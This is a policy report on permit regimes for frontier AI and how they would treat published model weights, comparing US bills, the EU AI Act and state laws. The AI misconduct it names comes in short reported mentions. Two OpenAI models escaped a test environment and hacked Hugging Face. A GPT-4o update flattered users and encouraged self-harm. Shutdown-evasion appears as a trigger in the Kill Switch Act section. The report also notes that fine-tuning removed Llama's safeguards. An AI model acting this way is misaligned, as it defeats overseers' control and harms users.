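# Permits for frontier AI and the publication of open model weights

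## What is an open-weight release, and what would a permit control?

A permit for frontier AI is government permission that a developer would need before releasing a highly capable AI model or, in stricter proposals, before training one. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each law and bill defines the term differently. Supporters want permits because they fear that such models could help people attack computer systems or build biological weapons. Any permit rule has to deal with two ways of releasing a model. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it as files that anyone may download, and neither the developer nor a government can take back the downloaded copies.

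### Weights and what people can do with them

Those files consist mostly of weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while those of a closed model stay with the developer.

Running a model means loading its weights into a computer's memory and using them to do arithmetic on whatever the user types. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help or knowledge. Meta's model Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, but two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can run it, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This is possible partly because the model uses only 42 billion of its weights at each step. Users without such machines can rent the model from another company,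 and seven online services offered it on the day it came out.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small and specialised set of examples, and it changes the weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of an engineer who trains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, as it did when somebody turned Meta's earlier Llama model into "badLlama". A model that one party makes by altering another's weights is called a derivative model. Customers of a closed model can sometimes fine-tune it too, but only through the developer's service and under its rules about what material they may use, and they never receive the altered weights.

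Open-weight and open-source releases are different, although companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2. With the weights alone, an outsider can run and adjust a model but cannot retrain it from scratch or change its basic design. Nobel and colleagues compare trying to do so to working out a recipe from the finished cake. Fully open releases are rare among well-known models. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable releases and found none that included the training data information required by the standard open-source definition. A Swiss public consortium did publish the weights, data and training code of its national model, and Nvidia has published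 much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into seven components, from hardware and data to the people who build it, and criticize policymakers for looking almost only at the weights. That focus is probably right for a permit rule, because the weights are what let a stranger run the model, though publishing the data as well helps researchers a good deal.

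### Four differences that matter to a regulator

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to be downloaded more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working. Governments can also make use of a developer's ability to disable a model, where the developer has it. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users after a US export control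 order, according to ChinaTechNews.com (*OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release*, 2026).

The developer also cannot see how people use the weights, because a copy on somebody's own machine sends nothing back. A company that sells access can check who its customers are, watch for signs of abuse and close accounts. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since hosting companies can watch their own customers, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, concede that closed developers have only a narrow view of what customers build with their models. But that view still lets closed developers catch some misuse that a publisher of weights would not see.

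Users can alter the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave these programs off. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, which enough fine-tuning can remove. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest models still takes serious computing power and skill, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But only one such group has to do the work, because it can then publish the altered version for everyone else.

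Finally, copies spread across national borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest for this reason. A review by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that developers had made more than 170,000 derivative models from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). An earlier Hugging Face review found that most of the large open models released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a summary by 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). To find out who was responsible for such a model, an official would have to trace it through several companies and at least two legal systems.

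People want open weights for these same properties. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, a researcher can study the inside of a model, and no supplier can cut either of them off. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to publish more capable weights but expects open-weight models to need a separate safety regime, because users can modify them and developers cannot recall them.

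### From registration to a permit to train

People often use "licensing" to mean any official control over AI releases, but these controls vary widely in strength. Suppose a company called Larch has trained a frontier model. It first plans to sell access, then considers publishing the weights instead.

Registration is the mildest control. Larch tells an authority that the model exists, who built it and perhaps how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) went into it, but doesn't need anyone's approval. If Larch sells access, the entry stays useful because Larch can amend it whenever the model changes, and an official who hears of a problem can call the company that is able to fix it. If Larch publishes the weights, the same entry is accurate on the day of release, but within weeks other companies may be hosting the model and strangers may have modified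 it. The official can still call Larch, which can answer questions but can do little about copies it doesn't control. Somebody would also have to decide whether each maker of a derivative model must register. Requiring this for a family as large as Qwen would make the register very long.

Compulsory testing adds a duty to let officials, or a laboratory they approve, examine the model before release. Testers can examine a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and account checks on. If they miss something, they can test again later and Larch can repair the fault. For published weights, they have to test what somebody could turn the model into, with the filters off and after hostile fine-tuning. They also have to finish before publication, because anything they find later can serve only as a warning. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the danger thresholds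 lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. A testing duty alone leaves the decision with Larch, which could release the model even if it failed the tests badly.

If the authority has the power to block a release, it can act on what the testers find. The release goes ahead unless officials object, typically within a fixed period. This deadline matters far more for published weights than for a closed model, where an order to stop works nearly as well in the second month as on the first day. An order that arrives a day after the weights are published can make Larch and the download sites remove the files, which makes the model harder to find, but it does not remove the copies people already have. The United States came close to this kind of control in the summer of 2026. OpenAI delayed its closed model GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI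 releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, described it as the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process.

A permit requirement reverses the default, so Larch may not release the model until an official approves. If the authority is short of staff and has not finished its review by the planned date, Larch can go ahead under a power to block but must wait under a permit rule. At present, developers commonly make this decision themselves. Meta, for instance, tested Muse Spark Open against its own safety framework, concluded that the model met the thresholds for release and published it.

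If Larch sells access, the authority can attach continuing conditions to the permit, such as checking customers' identities and reporting incidents, and can withdraw the permit if Larch breaks them. If Larch publishes the weights, it can no longer meet most such conditions, and withdrawing the permit would do little except stop Larch from distributing more copies. The authority is in effect making a decision it cannot revisit, so it would probably be more cautious. A carefully drafted rule would also treat publication and selling access as separate acts. Otherwise Larch could obtain a permit for the closed version, with all its conditions, and publish the same weights a year later.

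The strongest control is a permit to train. Larch would need approval before the model exists, so the authority would have nothing to test and would have to judge from the planned training compute, the company's security and its stated intentions. The two plans again look much alike at this stage, because there are no weights yet to publish or sell access to. An authority that disliked publication could require Larch to keep the weights secret as a condition of the training permit. A training permit would probably not cover a person who later fine-tunes somebody else's published weights. Fine-tuning needs a small fraction of the original compute, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers would exempt that person too.

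### Permits and licence terms

Published weights usually come with a licence, a private document in which the developer sets the conditions for using its work. It is unrelated to government permission. Lambert sorts these licences into permissive ones, which let people use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the notice, and custom ones, which add further conditions. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba and OpenAI have used Apache 2.0. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, requires a security review of companies above $10 billion, but as a contract term and not a regulation.

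A permit binds the developer before release, while licence terms bind the people who download the model afterwards, and the developer has to enforce those terms. Nobel and colleagues think that badLlama plausibly broke Meta's licence, but it still circulated. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms. A government could require certain licence terms as a condition of a permit, but it would then rely on the developer to sue people who misuse the model, and the developer cannot see who is using it.

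### Who publishes capable weights in late 2026

Chinese laboratories publish most of the capable open-weight models. At the start of December 2026 the leading one was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed the best closed models by about three months on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The other main Chinese publishers are Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 at the end of October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

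The list of US open-weight models has changed quickly. In mid-October, Meta presented Muse Spark Open as the most capable US open-weight model to date. It held that position until 1 December, when Amazon (2026) announced the open weights of Ergo in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*. Ergo now leads the US models on Raschka's index. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and two newer firms, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI, have also trained large open-weight models.

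Some of these companies publish only part of what they build. Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, as Kitson noted in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). OpenAI sells access to its leading models and is on the list because of the gpt-oss family, which Hugging Face announced in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight releases includes no later OpenAI release.

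## Which American proposals would require permission to release a frontier model?

No act of Congress requires Meta or Amazon to get permission before publishing weights. Since 2023, legislators, companies and campaigners have put forward proposals that would fully or partly introduce such a requirement. Most would treat publishing weights as a kind of release. They differ much more on whether an official could refuse permission, and most of the bills now before Congress give officials no such power outside an emergency.

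### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of requiring permits reached Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would issue permits, which he called licences, for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke them. His written testimony covered both the development and the release of powerful models, so publishing the weights of one would have needed permission. He also told the senators that he did not want to slow smaller-scale open-source work.

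The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, turned the idea into a short framework that September. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To keep it, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The framework required a licence to develop a model but did not mention publishing one. The senators were aware of the issue, since in June they had written to Meta about the leak of its first LLaMA model. They also wanted export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download them.

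Much of the theory behind these proposals comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of several AI companies. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use. They proposed safety standards, registration and some means of enforcement. One option they discussed for enforcement was requiring a licence to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to train them. Open release was central to their worry about spread, and they thought it prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous models until somebody could show that this was safe.

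In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a model bill for AI permits. A new federal agency would have sorted AI systems by level of concern and issued permits for the most worrying ones at several stages, including training and deployment. The deployment permit would presumably have covered publishing a model's weights too. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025

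Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill addresses open weights more directly than any other proposal. It defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". It does not define "open-source", which in its strict sense excludes most open-weight models. This probably makes no difference, because a developer who posts weights for download has still released the model outside its custody.

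The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Developers of covered systems would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

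The bill requires a developer to take part in the testing but not to pass it, so it only resembles a permit requirement. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks found, but the bill contains no power to forbid a release based on that report. A developer whose model did very badly could publish the weights immediately afterward. The bill also sets no time limit for testing and does not define "participate", so the department might argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished. That would give officials some power to delay a release, though a court might not accept the argument.

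The daily fine works better for closed models than for open ones. If a company sells access without joining the program, the fine gives it a reason to join or to switch the model off. If it has already published the weights, it can presumably stop the fine by joining late, but copies of them will remain in circulation.

The bill defines a developer to include anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. It has no exemption for small firms, so a small company that downloaded a model above the threshold, fine-tuned it heavily and offered the result to customers would have to join the program. For a popular open-weight model, this could mean thousands of participants.

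The bill might lead to a real permit later, because within 360 days of enactment the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and "licensing requirements". The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, up to nationalization. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), a bill-tracking page, listed no later action as of June 2026.

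### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's framework

The most prominent call for a power to block releases now comes from Anthropic, which would itself be subject to it. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. Amodei wrote that this had been right while the dangers were unclear, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had since shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

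His proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body authorized by the government, would test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it, though reversal would not work once weights had been published.

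Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that gives its models away may earn little from them, but the spending test could still cover it.

The framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas Anthropic would have independent evaluators examine a developer's models "regularly" and review a risk report that the developer publishes at least every six months. The framework presents the power to block models as a set of options. These would let an agency act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, chosen an unqualified evaluator or given it too little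 time or access, or if the assessment found that models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use.

Most of these measures could be taken only after a release. An order to restrict access would accomplish little if the model's weights were already public, which would leave fines and a ban on the developer's next model. Those penalties might well deter a company that plans to stay in business, but they would not protect anyone from the model it had already published.

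The framework also has no provision specifically about open weights. Its security rules concern theft, and its list of reportable incidents includes only the unauthorized removal or malicious alteration of weights. However, a developer would have to publish a new system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, when it deployed a model under "materially weaker safeguards" than a comparable earlier one. Publishing the weights of a model that the company had previously kept on its own servers would surely count, because users could then remove the safeguards. Anthropic addressed open weights separately in a July 2026 statement.

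The framework also includes possible limits on the agency's power. Policymakers could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, or bar it from acting on its own judgment of risk. These limits address a reasonable fear of political favouritism, but officials may not have time for a lawsuit before an open release. Anthropic would allow temporary measures or a fast-tracked case when the danger is imminent, and officials would probably need one or the other for an open-weight release.

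Eight days earlier, OpenAI had asked for less in its own blueprint, which does not let the evaluator block deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Axios judged that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and expected critics to accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the proposal had the taste of a market leader wanting to freeze the market, but conceded that this was difficult to prove (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*, 2026). Anthropic does sell access to its models, so a rule that made open publication harder would also burden some of its competitors, though that doesn't settle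 whether the policy is a good one. By December no bill before Congress had adopted the proposal.

### Khanna's planned ban on self-improving AI

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a different kind of restriction in September 2026. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). "Self-improving" or "recursive" AI generally means systems that build their own more capable successors. Common Dreams described the ban as temporary and as part of a comprehensive bill to regulate the industry (*Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026).

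The ban would restrict one way of developing AI, so publishing the weights of a conventionally trained model would not in itself break it. The difficult case is a published model good enough at AI research for strangers to use in a self-improving system. They would be breaking the ban, but officials would have to find them. To prevent such use, Khanna would also need a rule about publication.

### Bills that stop short of a permit

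The main effort in the House has been bipartisan and more cautious. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire private auditors licensed by a federal office, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The models themselves would not need a licence. If an auditor found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The draft's table of contents, which Trahan's office published in *The Great American AI Act*, also lists a report on the security of model weights and open source. The House Democratic Commission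 on AI opposed the draft within hours.

Obernolte and Trahan then revised the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which closely fits the release of open weights. It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so publishing a closed model's weights later would require a new public report on the model's risks.

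But the developer may publish that report at the same moment as the weights, and nobody has to approve it. One clause resembles a permit, since a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and officials have no stated ground for rejecting a complete one. The clause therefore amounts to company registration, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to register.

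Some publishers of weights could also fall outside the bill's size tests. A "large" developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A well-funded laboratory that gave away everything it made could meet the spending test but not the revenue test, and so would not have to file a statement or hire auditors. It would still have to issue the public report, and the bill's emergency powers would still apply to it.

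Those emergency powers are the closest the bill comes to letting the government block a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary could limit an order to "particular means or channels of access", and so could forbid a developer to publish weights but let it keep selling access. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

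Such an order could stop an open release if officials knew that one was coming. They would often know about releases by the very largest developers, because those developers' auditors have continuing access and must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. A smaller developer could publish without warning.

The order would be much less effective after the weights were published. By default it applies to every model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original weights, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not bind someone who downloaded the weights and works independently. The Secretary might try to issue a separate order against that person, but orders can be directed only at "frontier developers", and it is unclear from the definitions whether fine-tuning someone else's model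 makes a person one.

The bill partly accepts a common argument from publishers of weights, that their model adds little danger because the same knowledge is available elsewhere. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, such as a textbook rather than a rival's open-weight model. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by early September.

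Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Act (S. 5061) the same week. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce, and to list it in a public registry. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the agency would offer advice but could not require approval or changes. The bill would make the voluntary testing under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 mandatory. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, wording that suits open-weight models because other people will modify them after release.

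Three weeks of access is useful but not critical for a closed model, whereas for published weights it could be the only chance to persuade a developer to wait. The penalty for skipping it is weak because the Attorney General must give notice and allow seven days to comply before imposing fines, which start at $100,000 a day. A developer could publish without warning, give the agency the weights within those seven days and pay nothing. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the end of the session.

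### A duty to shut down a model that anyone can copy

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, which raises a hard question about open weights. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Politico, in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), reported that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down, throttle or suspend a model if, for instance, the model tried to evade shutdown or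 its conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

OpenAI could shut down the models in that incident because it was running them itself. Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical developer in the previous section, has published its weights. Whether Larch can comply depends on what it must be able to shut down.

If a shutdown duty covers only computers that Larch controls, Larch can publish freely. In an emergency, it would switch off its own service while other people's copies kept running. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, limited its shutdown duty in this way to models and derivatives under the developer's control. This approach is workable, but it excuses the developer from shutting down the copies that officials would have the most trouble stopping.

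If the duty covers the model wherever it runs, Larch breaks the law by publishing it. Congress would have banned large open-weight releases without voting on a ban, and no official would weigh the benefits of a particular release, as a permit authority could. Larch might try to build in a switch, such as a program that checks with its servers before the model will run, but users could delete the check because they would have the files and could write their own software to run them.

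A middle reading would require Larch to do whatever remained possible. It could take down its own download page, ask Hugging Face and other hosts to do the same, and warn the companies it knew to be running the model. These steps would probably stop most commercial use fairly quickly, but they would not affect private copies. The sponsors should specify in the text which reading they intend. One supporter, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said in the release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that the largest developers would have to keep the ability to "contain or shut down their most powerful systems". Taken literally, that requirement is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of those systems at all.

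### The proposals compared

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026. Any it has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Power to block a release | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | Developing or releasing a model above a capability threshold | New federal agency | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence | Included in "release"; smaller open-source work left alone |
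| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developing a sophisticated general-purpose model | Independent oversight body | Yes, through the licence | No separate mention |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Training or deploying a system of high concern | New federal agency | Yes, by refusing a permit | Presumably count as deployment |
| Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (2025) | Deploying a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Only if the developer refuses to take part in testing | Expressly count as deployment |
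| Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Compute above 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Government agency, relying on independent evaluators; possibly a court | Yes, in several optional forms, many of them usable only after release | No specific provision |
| Khanna's plan (September 2026) | Developing self-improving AI | Congress, through a ban lasting until federal safeguards exist | Bans a kind of development | Outside the ban itself |
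| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Being a large frontier developer | Licensed private auditors; courts | Through a court, at an attorney general's request | A report on weight and open-source security |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Deploying or substantially modifying a frontier model | Secretary of Commerce in emergencies | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | Count as deployment; later publication needs a new report |
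| Secure AI Act, S. 5061 (July 2026) | Introducing a dangerous-capability model into commerce | None; the National Security Agency advises | No | Probably included; the agency receives the weights 21 days early |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | A serious incident involving a very large developer's model | Secretary of Homeland Security | Can order a shutdown after an incident | Depends on whether the duty covers copies outside the developer's control |

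## How do the rules now in force treat published weights?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before publishing weights, though the developer may have to test the model and report on it. The US government also runs a voluntary review program for frontier models, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

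### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models. The European Commission takes these to be models trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under the Act, the company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider, and offering the model as a free download counts as putting it on the market.

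Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Open-source providers don't have to prepare the documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative, but they still have to write the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify, they must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a summary of guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2025. They don't have to publish the training data itself, so "open source" is used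 more loosely here than in the standard definition.

The law firm Freshfields calls the conditions stringent, and the one on licences excludes some well-known models. The permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, which require larger hosting businesses to sign their own agreement, would probably fail that test. Meta would then owe regulators the same paperwork as the developer of a closed model, a small burden for a company of its size.

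### Why the exemption ends for the most capable models

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Providers of these models have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. They must test their models, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

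The Act exempts open models from documentation requirements because outsiders can already examine them. That reasoning does not extend to safety, since a model that anyone can inspect may still help someone build a weapon. Under the Act's preamble, an open-source licence is therefore not enough to excuse the provider of a systemic-risk model from its duties.

Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 test or learning that they will meet it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this duty applies to open-source models and starts during development. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to publish, because compliance is harder to secure after an open release.

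However, the Commission cannot use the notice to delay a release. Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, realizes in March that its training run will pass 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission, tests the model, decides for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable and publishes the weights in June. Larch does not have to observe a waiting period or get approval first.

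Larch can show that it has met its duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which was drafted for this purpose. A company that signs the code must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release, so officials may not see the report until the weights are already public. The code also requires signatories to guard a model's weights, but only until they publish them.

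In November 2025 the Commission proposed its main package of amendments to the Act, the "digital omnibus", which dealt mostly with the timetable for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the open-source exemption or the 10^25 presumption.

### Who answers for a modified model

Other people will modify published weights, so the Commission had to decide when one of them takes over the original developer's duties. Its guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If Larch was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, another company would become the provider of its own version only if it used more than 10^25 operations to modify the model. It would then have the systemic-risk duties too. As CADE notes, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the AI Office will base its enforcement on them.

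Hardly any fine-tuning comes near the threshold of one-third of the original compute. This sensibly spares thousands of small developers from duties they could not meet, but it also spares a person who strips out a model's refusals. That person could break other laws, such as those against helping with a crime, but would have no duties as a model provider.

The guidelines also cover models that reach Europe indirectly. Suppose a company in Singapore builds an app on Moonshot's weights and sells the app in the EU. According to Freshfields, the original developer is generally still the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded such use, the app's maker becomes the provider of a model it did not train. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU in licences for its Hunyuan models. If other publishers did the same, small firms could end up responsible for testing very large models.

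### The power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine a model itself and tell a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

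This is the strongest power over released models in any of these laws, but it works much better against closed models than open ones. OpenAI could block European customers within hours, but Larch could not "recall" weights it had already published. Larch would mainly risk a fine, which a laboratory with no European business might not worry much about.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Any developer of such a model must publish a short report on it at or before release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.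 Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds and requires large developers to register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is similar, but adds yearly independent audits from 2028. California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluation and dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

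California's law neither exempts open weights nor places extra duties on those who publish them. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors later used the same wording. California also requires large developers to explain how they protect their "unreleased" weights, and that word is the clearest sign that the drafters had open releases in mind. New York and Illinois likewise regulate developers by size and compute, regardless of how they release a model.

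The laws affect publishers of weights unevenly. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia easily exceed the revenue threshold, while a newer firm such as Arcee AI probably doesn't. Some capable open-weight models may also take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because they use only a fraction of their weights at each step. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used that much compute itself, which excludes practically everyone who fine-tunes somebody else's model.

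Incident reporting will also produce less information about open models. Their developers will usually hear of an incident from a journalist or a victim, if at all, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when they find out.

A company's duty to follow its own plan could restrict publication more than the rest of the law does. If Larch's plan rules out publishing any model that gives real help with biological weapons, Larch would break California law by publishing one. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise little. Larch could rewrite its plan first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but weakening the plan just before a risky release would attract attention.

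Legislators in California and New York considered going further. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped this ban. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included the shutdown duty from California's vetoed SB 1047, so publishers of weights do not have to show that they could switch a model off.

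These laws may not last. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a lighter federal law, and in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge the state laws in court.

### The voluntary federal review

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order's review provisions do not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

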